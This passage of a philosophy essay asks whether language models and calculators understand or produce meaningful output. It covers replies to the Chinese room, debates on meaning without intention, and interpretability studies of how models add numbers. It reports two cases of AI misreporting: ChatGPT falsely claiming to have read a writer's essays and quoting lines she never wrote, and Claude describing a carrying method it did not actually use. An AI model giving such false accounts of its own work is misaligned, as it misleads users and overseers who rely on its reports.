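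This doesn't follow, because something inside a person can do what the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Jack Copeland: parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole points out that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?", the reply would not give Searle's height. Dyer imagines that the man believes in democracy, while the Chinese answers express the views of a communist who knows a great deal about Chinese culture. Both suggest that the program might create a second mind that shares the man's brain.

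These objections show that something might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, but they don't show that anything does. Searle complains that defenders of the systems reply assume that the system understands because its answers are good. He adds that we can describe a stomach as processing information, but nobody thinks stomachs understand anything.

### The robot reply

Other critics agree that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but think that it could understand if it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Its symbol for hamburgers could then be connected to hamburgers. Searle replies that these critics already concede that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs. The man doesn't know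 this, so the symbols are only more shapes to him.

Jerry Fodor objected at the time that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and the world, so its failure doesn't show that every kind would fail. The objection seems fair, because on theories that trace content to causes or selection, a state can be about hamburgers even if no part of the system recognises the connection. The optic nerve, for example, carries signals from a hamburger to the brain without recognising the hamburger.

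Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, calls the argument "a dud" because it doesn't refute the claim that computers can think or do think. Searle's official conclusion is only that running a program could not be sufficient for understanding, and he accepts that an artificial machine might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. So even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open that a machine could both calculate and understand, as long as it doesn't understand merely because it runs the right program.

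### Two senses of "understanding"

"Understanding" can mean the conscious experience of grasping what something means. It can also mean the ability to explain a thing, apply it, correct mistakes about it and extend it to new cases. Searle's Chinese room example is persuasive partly because the man in the room lacks both kinds of understanding of Chinese. He has no experience of grasping the Chinese story he is given, and if we asked him in English what it was about, he couldn't tell us.

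The experience of understanding and the ability to do sums don't always go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who hears "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" and correctly answers 12, but has the conscious experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14. If this person always responded correctly, it would be strange to say that they misunderstood sums. Pupils can also feel sure that they understand how to carry and then get the next sum wrong. A mathematics teacher in a dreamless sleep still understands addition.

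When we say that someone understands addition, then, we usually mean that they have a lasting ability. Still, only a conscious being may be able to have this ability in full. Goff's view of conscious thought suggests this, and Searle later presented the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness as well as intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument doesn't directly support the extension to consciousness.

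Dietrich goes further and doubts that there is any single thing called understanding one's own symbols. If it takes further symbols to understand a symbol, a system would have to understand those too, and so on without end. If we stop the regress by appealing to a special inner understanding, he thinks we are really talking about consciousness or a sense of self. Whether or not he is right about that, it helps to consider the abilities separately. Here is what a person who understands "2 + 3 = 5" can typically do:

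| Ability or state | An ordinary calculator | A matter of degree? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unfamiliar sums | yes, up to its limit of digits | yes |
| Apply the sum to eggs, stairs or days | no, the user does this | yes |
| Work out what to add to 2 to get 5 | only if the user enters 5 − 2 | yes |
| Explain why the answer is 5 | no | yes |
| Notice and correct a wrong answer | no, apart from a few built-in error messages | yes |
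| Recognise the same fact in "II + III = V" | no | yes |
| See that a problem calls for this sum | no | yes |
| Know that the numerals stand for numbers | disputed, but it can't show that it does | partly |
| Experience understanding the sum | presumably not | disputed |

Children acquire these abilities gradually. Cheng and Kibbe (2025) gave 99 American children aged four to six problems about small quantities, without written numerals. The children found it easier to work out a total than a missing part of one. Children can also have only a partial knowledge of what numerals stand for. A child may recite the number words in order without realising that each stands for exactly one more than the last. *Semantic Cognition and Mathematics Understanding* (2026) counts this realisation among the insights that emerge as children learn mathematics, and argues that a rough sense of quantity doesn't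 explain it.

These abilities come in degrees, but a calculator doesn't have a little of each. It is better than any person at unfamiliar sums, has a trace of error checking, and has none of the other abilities we can test. It is harder to say whether experience comes in degrees. People can be more or less clearly aware of what they are thinking, but a thing seems to have either some experience or none.

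Engineers could add many of the missing abilities. In 1990, Dyer described an imaginary program called COUNT, which would store facts about numbers and remember its own past calculations. It could explain in English how to tell even numbers from odd ones and how a numeral differs from the quantity it stands for. Dyer expected that as such a program improved, people would become less inclined to say it didn't know what it was doing. If understanding is an ability, COUNT would understand "2 + 3 = 5" much better than a calculator does, although a four-year-old might still be better at applying the sum to real objects such as eggs.

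Searle could translate COUNT's questions and answers into Chinese and put the man back in the room. The man would then explain even numbers perfectly without knowing that he was talking about numbers. A defender of COUNT could reply that the man's ignorance doesn't matter, just as it didn't on the football field, because the abilities belong to the whole system. To answer this, Searle would have to say what COUNT still lacked. If it had every ability on the list, he might be able to name only the experience.

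## Whether words have meaning when their producer intends nothing

People can learn from a device whether or not it understands anything. Restall (2024), in *What do calculators tell us about meaning?*, gives the example of a calculator that shows 245 × 46 = 11,270. The user learns a fact, although the calculator has no beliefs or knowledge to pass on. Restall adds that people learn basic arithmetic through their ability to count, and that calculators don't count things in anything like the way people do.

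If a friend had told us the product, we would have relied on what the friend knew and meant. With a calculator, we might rely only on indication, as when we see smoke and infer a fire. But a row of coloured lights could indicate the product just as reliably, and we would learn nothing from them until someone explained the code. We can read 11,270 without an explanation because we already know decimal notation. This suggests that the display has an expression meaning, the same one the figure would have in a book. Perhaps, though, the display means nothing, and we only treat it as if it did.

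If a machine such as a calculator or a language model intends nothing, does its output still mean anything? Some AI systems may have intentions, but that is a separate question.

### Bats, glasses and tall children

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have none of the right kind. If we grant that language models lack these intentions, the argument's success depends on whether literal meaning requires them.

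Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the word "bat". Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally assume she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention, rather than the audience's interpretation, decides which kind of bat she was talking about, even when no other interpretation would be reasonable.

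Pronouns raise the same problem, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will picture Maya in her own glasses. But if we know that Sita needs her red glasses to see anything far away, we can easily take the second sentence to be about Sita. Maya could also be wearing Sita's glasses, or Sita could be wearing Maya's.

A speaker who calls someone "tall" has to have a comparison in mind. Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-old boys, whose average height Hattiangadi and Schoubye give as 102 to 109 centimetres, and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. They conclude that if a language model produces a sentence like this and intends neither comparison, there is no fact about what it has said.

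Not every word is ambiguous or depends on context in these ways. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument:

1. A word is in itself only a sound or a shape, and there are infinitely many possible languages in which it could mean different things.
2. Conventions give it a standing meaning in a community, but conventions are arbitrary and vary with time and place.
3. Communication succeeds only if the speaker and the audience arrive at the same interpretation.
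4. The speaker's intention determines which conventions apply on a particular occasion.

"There is something in the boot" concerns footwear in Canadian English but could concern a car in British English, so we need to know which variety the speaker is using. But someone in Toronto can't use the sentence to talk about a car, even if they intend to, if they have no reason to expect Canadians to understand it that way. Speakers don't have to think about conventions, though. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow the intention to be implicit, so roughly, it is enough that a thought about the flying animal leads someone to say "bat".

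### Ersatz meaning

If the output of language models is meaningless, we need to explain how people learn so much from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers supply the meaning. They adapt an example from Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling through sand happens to leave a trail shaped like an English sentence. The ant has said nothing, but a passer-by will probably read the trail as English, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning that rests on this pretence *ersatz* meaning.

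Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about which kind of bat this reply concerns. The user assumes it concerns the animal, because otherwise it would be irrelevant to the question and obviously false. By choosing the reading most likely to be informative, the user can gain a true belief, and often knowledge.

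This explains why we choose one reading over another, but not why the reading we choose is so often true. If the ant's trail spelled out that a bat was stuck in the window and there was one, that would be luck, and the passer-by would not have learned it from the trail. A calculator's display, by contrast, depends on the sum in a regular way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how we gain knowledge from a machine that tells us nothing. Part of the answer must be that the machine is reliable, as a thermometer is, and pretending that someone wrote the figure does not make the machine more reliable.

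### How ambiguous numerals are

Numerals are far less ambiguous than "bat" or "she". In decimal notation, "5" has no second, unrelated sense, and it doesn't stand for different numbers in different sentences. But what a numeral stands for can still depend on the notation. A reader in Germany, where decimals are written with a comma, could take 11,270 for a little over eleven. A programmer who writes "10 errors" on a whiteboard may mean two, because "10" stands for two in binary.

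We can work out which notations would make Restall's equation true. In base *b*, the numeral 245 stands for 2*b*² + 4*b* + 5, the numeral 46 stands for 4*b* + 6, and 11,270 stands for *b*⁴ + *b*³ + 2*b*² + 7*b*. If we set the product of the first two equal to the third and rearrange, we get:

(*b* − 10)(*b*³ + 3*b*² + 4*b* + 3) = 0

The second bracket is never zero when *b* is positive, so the equation is true only in base ten. (2 + 3 = 5, however, is true in every base from six upwards.) Someone who already knew that the equation was true could work out that it was in decimal, much as the chatbot's user can tell that the reply is about animals. But a person who needs a calculator to multiply 245 by 46 doesn't yet know that it is true. They read the display as decimal because of the convention that calculators use decimal notation, rather than by a charitable guess, and then learn that the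 equation is true.

The people who designed the calculator also intended its display to follow that convention. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a precise thermometer that shows a temperature nobody has ever thought about. Its figure still seems to refer to that temperature, because its makers intended any figure it showed to refer to a temperature. A similar intention would cover every sum on a calculator. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) also mentions that programmers' intentions might stand in for those an AI system lacks.

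Designers' intentions settle the meaning of numerals much better than the meaning of words. Once someone has decided that a display will use decimal notation, no further intention is needed for each figure, so a calculator's 5 can mean five even if meaning requires an intention somewhere. But intending a chatbot to produce English doesn't settle whether "bat" in one of its sentences means the animal or the sports equipment.

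The general argument about sounds and shapes applies to numerals, since the shape 5 could have stood for eight. But the argument shows only that something has to connect the shape with a convention. It doesn't show that this has to be a new intention each time, or an intention of whatever produces the shape.

### The reply from convention

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) start from three claims that can't all be true: chatbots produce meaningful text, text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. They reject the second claim, which they think is false even when the speaker is human.

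Stone and Stojnić have a practical reason for holding that the text is meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose some of her essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading every word and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call these statements false only if they mean what they appear to mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the statements are false on their most natural interpretation, which is how they describe chatbots' errors, so the example doesn't settle whether the text itself has meaning.

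Slips of the tongue are better evidence. A quiz contestant might mean to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but say "rats" by mistake. The answer would be false and the contestant would lose the point, despite having no intention to say "rats" or to talk about rats. If literal meaning required such an intention, the answer would apparently be meaningless instead of false. In another of Stone and Stojnić's examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to their child but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, we would hardly say that the nurse only imagined that the message meant something.

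Stone and Stojnić explain these slips by how people produce words. A thought about dogs activates the entry for "dog" in the speaker's mental vocabulary, and the activation spreads to related entries, such as "cat" and "bone". The entry for "dog" is usually the most active, so the speaker says "dog", but sometimes another entry is more active and the speaker says that word instead. The most active entry determines which word the speaker has said, and the history of that entry determines which word it is. For example, "racket" for sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" for a noise is a separate word that imitates a sound.

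This account also explains Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best example. Sita's sentence is about an animal because she selected the word for the animal. When a speaker's intention and the selected word differ, as in the quiz, the meaning seems to depend on the word. The two usually agree, so it is easy to attribute the meaning to the intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model can't select one word "bat" over the other, since it represents both with the same vector, or list of numbers. But the vectors are the same only when the model begins to process a text. As Stone and Stojnić explain, the model then adjusts each vector to fit the surrounding words. Training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction near words like "tennis" and "serve", and in another near words like "din" and "banging". There is good evidence that models distinguish word senses in this way, and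 the distinctions affect what they produce next.

The account also applies to faulty calculators. In the calculator with the stuck bar, the chip selects 5 but the display shows the shape 6. Stone and Stojnić hold that a word can be badly misspelled or mispronounced and still be that word, so on their account this figure is a badly formed 5. In the calculator with the short circuit in its adder, the chip selects 5 for 2 + 2. This figure is a 5 and the answer is false, like the contestant's "rats". A user who sees only the displays can't tell these two kinds of fault apart.

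Stone and Stojnić say that a word selected by a machine has the meaning that convention gives it, and that a machine can conform to a convention without taking part in it. They compare the machine to a chess program, whose moves count as moves in chess even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

Pronouns are harder, because convention alone doesn't determine who "she" is. Stone and Stojnić argue that the structure of a text helps determine this more than people realise. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence lists two similar things that happened to him. They also borrow an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this odd, as if the speaker had used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. Thatcher is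 the only woman mentioned, and the sentence makes sense if "her" means Thatcher, but the parallel between the two halves leads people to expect a reference to Reagan. If listeners were simply trying to work out the speaker's intention, they should have no difficulty.

This is good evidence that rules restrict what a pronoun can refer to. But when Liz pokes someone, the rules don't determine whether she is reacting to Phil or adding to Stanley's troubles. Stone and Stojnić treat the sentence as having two possible structures, each of which determines who "him" refers to, so something still has to determine which structure an utterance has. A person's intention could do this, but in a language model it would have to be something in the process that produced the sentence, and their account of pronouns doesn't identify what.

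### Borrowed reference

What a name refers to depends very little on what the speaker has in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though he could not tell the two men apart.

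Luke can refer to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can also say something false by calling an elm "a beech", because experts and past speakers have settled what the word refers to. A language model learns from text whose words have this kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that a model can't refer to anything because it has only received strings of symbols, since those strings are already connected to the world.

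Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. Luke belongs to a community that uses the name, but it is unclear whether a language model belongs to one. They also consider whether a speaker must at least implicitly intend to use words as the community does, and leave open whether a model could have such an intention. They warn against asking more of models than of children, who refer to things successfully without any clear idea of a linguistic community.

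Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that this intention is essential, citing Saul Kripke, who held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am no longer talking about the emperor. Stone and Stojnić answer that the aardvark's name is a new word with the same spelling. This seems right, so the example shows how someone can break a chain of borrowing, but it doesn't show that every link requires an intention.

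Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, go further and try to explain meaning without any appeal to the speaker's intentions. They compare looking for meaning inside a computer to looking for a banknote's value in its threads and molecules. The value depends on how people use the note, and they think meaning likewise depends largely on a system's surroundings.

Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates loan applicants. Suppose it reports "Lucie is high risk." According to Cappelen and Dever, the report is about Lucie if she is the main source of the information the program received, even if some of that information is wrong. They take this idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who used it to explain how names change their reference. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later the villagers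 mistake a newcomer for him. At first "Turnip" still refers to the man who left. But as the villagers learn more about the newcomer, he becomes the main source of what they associate with the name, and eventually it refers to him.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many names have no single main source. A language model's training data mention countless people called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali were the main source, then when a program gave some other Muhammad his credit score, its output would refer to the boxer. Cappelen and Dever have a possible reply, because they think we should choose the account of reference that gives a system's users the most knowledge. The bank wants to know about its customer, and the customer's file is the source that matters for that purpose. Cappelen and Dever accept that this makes the program's content depend on what its users want to know. They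 say that a program's reports about the economy might concern the United States or only California, depending partly on its users' interests. On their view, a machine's words can have meaning without the machine intending anything, but that meaning still depends on people.

### Photocopies and invented names

One can also explain the meaning of machine-made text without treating the machine as a speaker. If a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and into a faulty photocopier that is making copies by accident, the copies will still be about Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald use this example to develop the idea that language models are *cultural technologies* like libraries and printing presses, which pass on meaning people have already created.

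The difficulty is that language models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another. From "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever thought it, because the program took its words from meaningful text and preserved the structure that connects them. A program that picks words at random might also produce a sentence by luck, but Lederman and Mahowald would count it as a string of meaningful words, not a meaningful sentence.

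They argue that language models are more like the program that replaces names. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns, so training would produce exactly the same model if people used English sentences in all the same places but with wildly different meanings. This is true, but a photocopier would also make the same marks whatever the page meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful because they preserve the meaning of the original. So the fact that a machine would produce the same marks either way can't show that the marks are meaningless.

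Lederman and Mahowald themselves see a bigger problem in names that a model invents. They asked GPT-4 to describe a historical figure of its choice under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but the model can't have copied this use from its training data if nobody had used the name for him before. The model's makers had no particular intention about the name, and a reader may not have worked out who it is. The user who wrote the prompt may have intended the name to refer to whoever fitted the description, but Lederman and Mahowald think it would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the same prompt.

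Stone and Stojnić reply that the description is enough. They imagine a friend who plays the same game with the politician Paul Barras in mind but gets the facts wrong, and they hold that the friend's text is still about Robespierre. This example is less convincing than their others, because we might just as well say that the friend described Barras badly. But a model with nobody in mind could not make that mistake, so the description may be the only guide to whom its text is about.

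New numerals don't raise this problem. A calculator may display an eight-digit numeral that nobody has ever written down, but the rules of decimal notation determine what it stands for from its digits and their order, so nobody has to name the number first.

### Using a practice that people maintain

Most theories of what gives a state content are about minds, and *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) argues that they are the wrong place to start with machine-made text. A word can get its meaning from a language that already exists, while a thought may have to get its content without such a source. Grindrod also draws on the philosopher Emma Borg's suggestion that people may need intentions to set up a convention but not every time they follow it. If so, a machine that intends nothing could still produce meaningful words, even if Grice is right that words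 first acquired their meanings through people's intentions.

Grindrod develops this idea in two ways. One uses Evans's later distinction between *producers* and *consumers* of a name. Producers deal directly with the person or thing named and can add new information about it. Consumers use the name relying on what others have passed on, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are always consumers, which use names in the full sense but depend on people to keep the names connected with the world. Evans thought that speakers must also intend to take part in the practice, a requirement Grindrod leaves out.

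Restall observes that people who count eggs and chairs keep numerals connected with quantities. In Evans's distinction between producers and consumers, a calculator that never counts anything could at most be a consumer of their practice. However, Evans's consumers have stored information about what a name refers to. A language model can produce the statements that five is prime and that it comes after four, whereas a calculator has circuits that handle 0101 correctly but no store of facts about five.

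Grindrod's other proposal avoids this requirement by applying Millikan's account of language to these models. For Millikan, words have proper functions too, because people keep reproducing them for the benefit that speakers and hearers get from the usual response. Whether a word has meaning on a particular occasion depends on whether that benefit helps explain why it appears. The ant's trail has the shape of a word by coincidence, so the benefit doesn't help explain it. The benefit does help explain the numerals on a calculator's display, because engineers chose those shapes knowing that people can respond to them. Grindrod thinks it also helps explain the words a language model produces, because training makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people have found each word useful.

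Grindrod admits that words such as "that" remain a problem. Philosophers who explain them without appealing to the speaker's intentions often rely on pointing, tone of voice or what is visible nearby, and a language model has little access to any of these. The case for meaning without intentions is therefore strongest for numerals and weakest for words whose reference depends on the situation.

### A proof that nobody has read

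Mathematicians have also written languages in which the meaning of an expression doesn't depend on the situation. One is Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Suppose an AI system that intends nothing writes a 17-million-line Lean proof of a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and a computer confirms every step before anyone has read it through.

Reading 17 million lines at one line per second, without a break, would take more than six months. So mathematicians would learn that the conjecture was true before anybody had read the whole proof. They would have to understand the statement at the end and the definitions it relied on, because if the file defined "prime" in some unusual way, the computer could accept every step of a correct proof of something else. But they could leave the steps in between to the computer, as Restall's user leaves the carrying to the calculator's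 chip.

On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the lines of this proof would have no literal meaning. Most of them would not even have ersatz meaning at first, because nobody would have read them and pretended that someone wrote them. Yet people would gain knowledge from the proof. One could accept this and say that the lines are just links in a reliable process, like the voltages in an adder.

But there is good reason to say the lines would be meaningful all along. Lean has to connect each name with a single definition before it can check a line, so the lines can't have the kind of ambiguity that made Sita's intention seem necessary. A proof this long would presumably also introduce many names of its own. Unlike "Marion Starlight", each of them needs a definition, which settles what the name stands for whether or not anyone has that meaning in mind.

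Human intentions would probably still play some part. A mathematician who ran the system would intend the whole file to prove the conjecture, but could hardly have an intention about each line. This intention would be general, like that of the engineers who wanted a calculator to display the right answer to any sum.

Suppose the system then found a shorter proof, of 75,000 lines. A person reading one line a minute for eight hours a day could finish it in a little over five months. They might learn why the conjecture is true, which a successful check alone does not explain. To do so, they would have to work out what the lines mean, and they would look to Lean's rules and definitions for that, not to anyone's intentions.

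## How language models add and what they say about it

When a language model answers a sum, decimal notation can give its printed 5 a meaning, much as Lean's definitions would give a meaning to each line of a long proof. Whether anything inside the model stands for five is a separate question. Engineers chose 0101 as a calculator's code for five and put it in a particular register, so we know where to look. A language model's codes emerged in training, so researchers have to find them.

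### Finding a number inside a network

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. It represents each token as a list of numbers. Dozens of layers each change the list slightly, and the last layer yields a score for every possible next token. To look for the result of a sum inside the model, researchers can train a simple program to guess the result from the list at a given layer. If the program guesses well, the list contains information about the result, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers also save part of the list while the model works on one problem and insert it while the model works on another. If the model then gives the first problem's answer, the inserted part can determine what the model writes.

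Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, did this with Gemma 4 12B, a model that accepts both text and images. They gave it additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, either as text or as a picture of the same text. At one late layer the list has 3,840 entries, and they searched it for 22 directions that carried the answer. When they swapped only the values along these directions between two problems, the model wrote the other problem's complete answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of problem.

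Both 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 come to 52, so the model might store 52 in one way or in several. The directions for text and for pictures differed. Using one set in place of the other, for the same operation, achieved only 53 per cent of the normal effect, but this rose to 91 per cent after a rotation and a change of scale. The two sets of numbers therefore have nearly the same arrangement and differ mainly in orientation and size.

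Gemma writes 52 one digit at a time, but its state already determines the second digit before it prints the first, so the state holds more than the next digit. Juan and colleagues tested this by separating the directions in the state that the output layer reads for the next digit from those it can't read. They then combined the readable part of the state for 52 with the unreadable part of the state for 57. The model wrote 57 in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent when the unreadable part came from an unrelated number.

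This is not quite the same as storing the number fifty-seven. When the two answers differed in both digits, as 52 and 67 do, the model wrote the hybrid 57 just over half the time, as if the hidden part recorded only which digit came next. But the hidden states did have a numerical arrangement. After aligning them across two kinds of problem, researchers could pick out the right number from 20 candidates about three quarters of the time.

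### Circles and narrow rules

An earlier study gives a clearer picture of how a list of numbers can store a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models' states fit a *helix*, which combines a position along a line with positions on several circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*a*/*T*, so 6, 36 and 96 share a place on the circle of ten. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the positions are:

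| Period of the circle | 36 | 59 | 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The largest circle would be enough if the model were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the circle of two, 94 and 95 are on opposite sides.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing its state for one of the numbers with the matching point on the helix. This had about 86 per cent of the effect of inserting the real state, compared with 37 per cent for a polynomial curve. They suspect that the model adds angles using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, but they could not find where it does this.

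In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles that suit decimal numbers rather than a circle of twelve months, and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers inserted the model's internal state for 6 + 8 into a question about months, it tended to answer February. When they inserted the state from the August question into a plain sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The same 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of those in their layer, do most of the adding in that layer for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent.

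Circles may matter less in newer models. Juan and colleagues found that the eleven most circle-like directions produced 23 per cent of the full effect in Gemma 4, compared with 84 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that models can develop similar representations of numbers that function in fundamentally different ways.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had described a much less tidy process. They examined four models and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, others respond to different patterns, and each adds a little to the score for 158. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the models' arithmetic, and the researchers could match 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a rule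 they recognised. They warned that people had drawn up the list of rules, and that models may learn other kinds of abstraction.

The two descriptions are more alike than they sound. A neuron that responds only when the sum is even follows a narrow rule, but it also helps fix a position on the circle of two. Feucht and colleagues found a pair of such neurons. Without them, the model shifted towards neighbouring answers, which were odd when the correct answer was even, or the reverse. Many narrow rules can therefore combine to form something systematic. A model that adds this way falls between the stored table of sums in Yudkowsky's parable and the calculator's adder.

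### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their method, introduced in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model with more readable components called *features*, each of which responds to something people can usually name. They follow the connections between features, then alter the original model to see whether the predicted effects occur. They estimate that the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are among these successes.

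For 36 + 59, the features form two paths that run side by side:

| | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one number is near 36, the other near 60 | one number ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. No step in this account carries a 1 from one column to the next.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text with no plus sign. In one example, the model is completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and it can work out the volume's year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

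Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found the model using a different one. They explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. Training shaped its circuits for addition because they produced right answers, while the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text.

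*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later study of newer Claude models that Anthropic published in July 2026, describes in more detail how what a model computes can differ from what it reports. It looks for internal directions that make a model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent one after another, in the order the calculation requires. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The directions for "nine" and then "seven" became prominent, though the model wrote neither word.

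But the model doesn't need these reportable states for everything it does with numbers. When it continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track the length of each line, but number words appear inside the model only if someone asks for the length. In one passage, its answer was 46. When the researchers replaced the reportable states for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to 65, but the line still broke in the same place. The model can apparently use a count in one form and report it in another.

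### Whether such a state stands for a number

A model may not use a state in its own calculation even if altering that state changes the answer predictably. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a feature that seems to record whether there is a 1 to carry in two-digit addition. Changing it from 1 to 0 for 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. An earlier benchmark had treated the feature as plausible, but the paper classes it as a "parasite", which works through a spurious pathway. Similarly, someone could solder an extra wire to a calculator so that a current in the wire lowered the tens digit by one. The effect would be predictable, but the calculator's adder would never have used the wire.

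Removing a state as well as altering it therefore helps show whether a model normally uses it. Without the 28 neurons, Llama 3.1 8B lost most of its ability to add, and removing the helix from GPT-J did about as much damage as removing the whole state. These results are good evidence that the models normally use these states.

A calculator would pass the same tests, though. If we overwrite 0101 with 0110 in the right register, the display will show 6, and if we remove the register, it will show no answer. Someone who thinks that 0101 merely has a role that we read as five can say the same about a point on a helix. The experiments establish that the role is real and not just a pattern the researcher imagines, but no experiment of this kind can show that having such a role is enough to make something about a number.

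They do show some differences from the calculator. No engineer assigned the codes, so the states can't get their content from a designer's decision about what each code stands for. The states also connect with months, days and hours as well as numerals, so to keep the doubled reading of Llama's states, we would have to say that it counts in half-months, half-days and half-hours.

We can also tell which stage a mistake comes from. Llama 3.1 8B often fails on questions like "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues moved its state from such questions into a plain sum, the model gave the correct total, such as 30, in 63 per cent of cases. The model seems to have added correctly and then converted the total into the wrong month. *Close enough?* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis for sums of about ten digits, where wrong answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes a hidden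 carry signal over a boundary.

But we need a standard to call these errors, as we did with the faulty calculators, and the model's workings help us less than the adder's repeated columns did. GPT-J's states change abruptly at 100, as if three-digit numbers were a separate topic, and it gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. We have reason to call it a bad adder because its training mostly favoured correct sums and because people want correct sums from it. On theories that trace content to selection, this is enough for the states to represent numbers. Those who think content requires caring or consciousness will want a different kind of evidence.

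### What the false report shows

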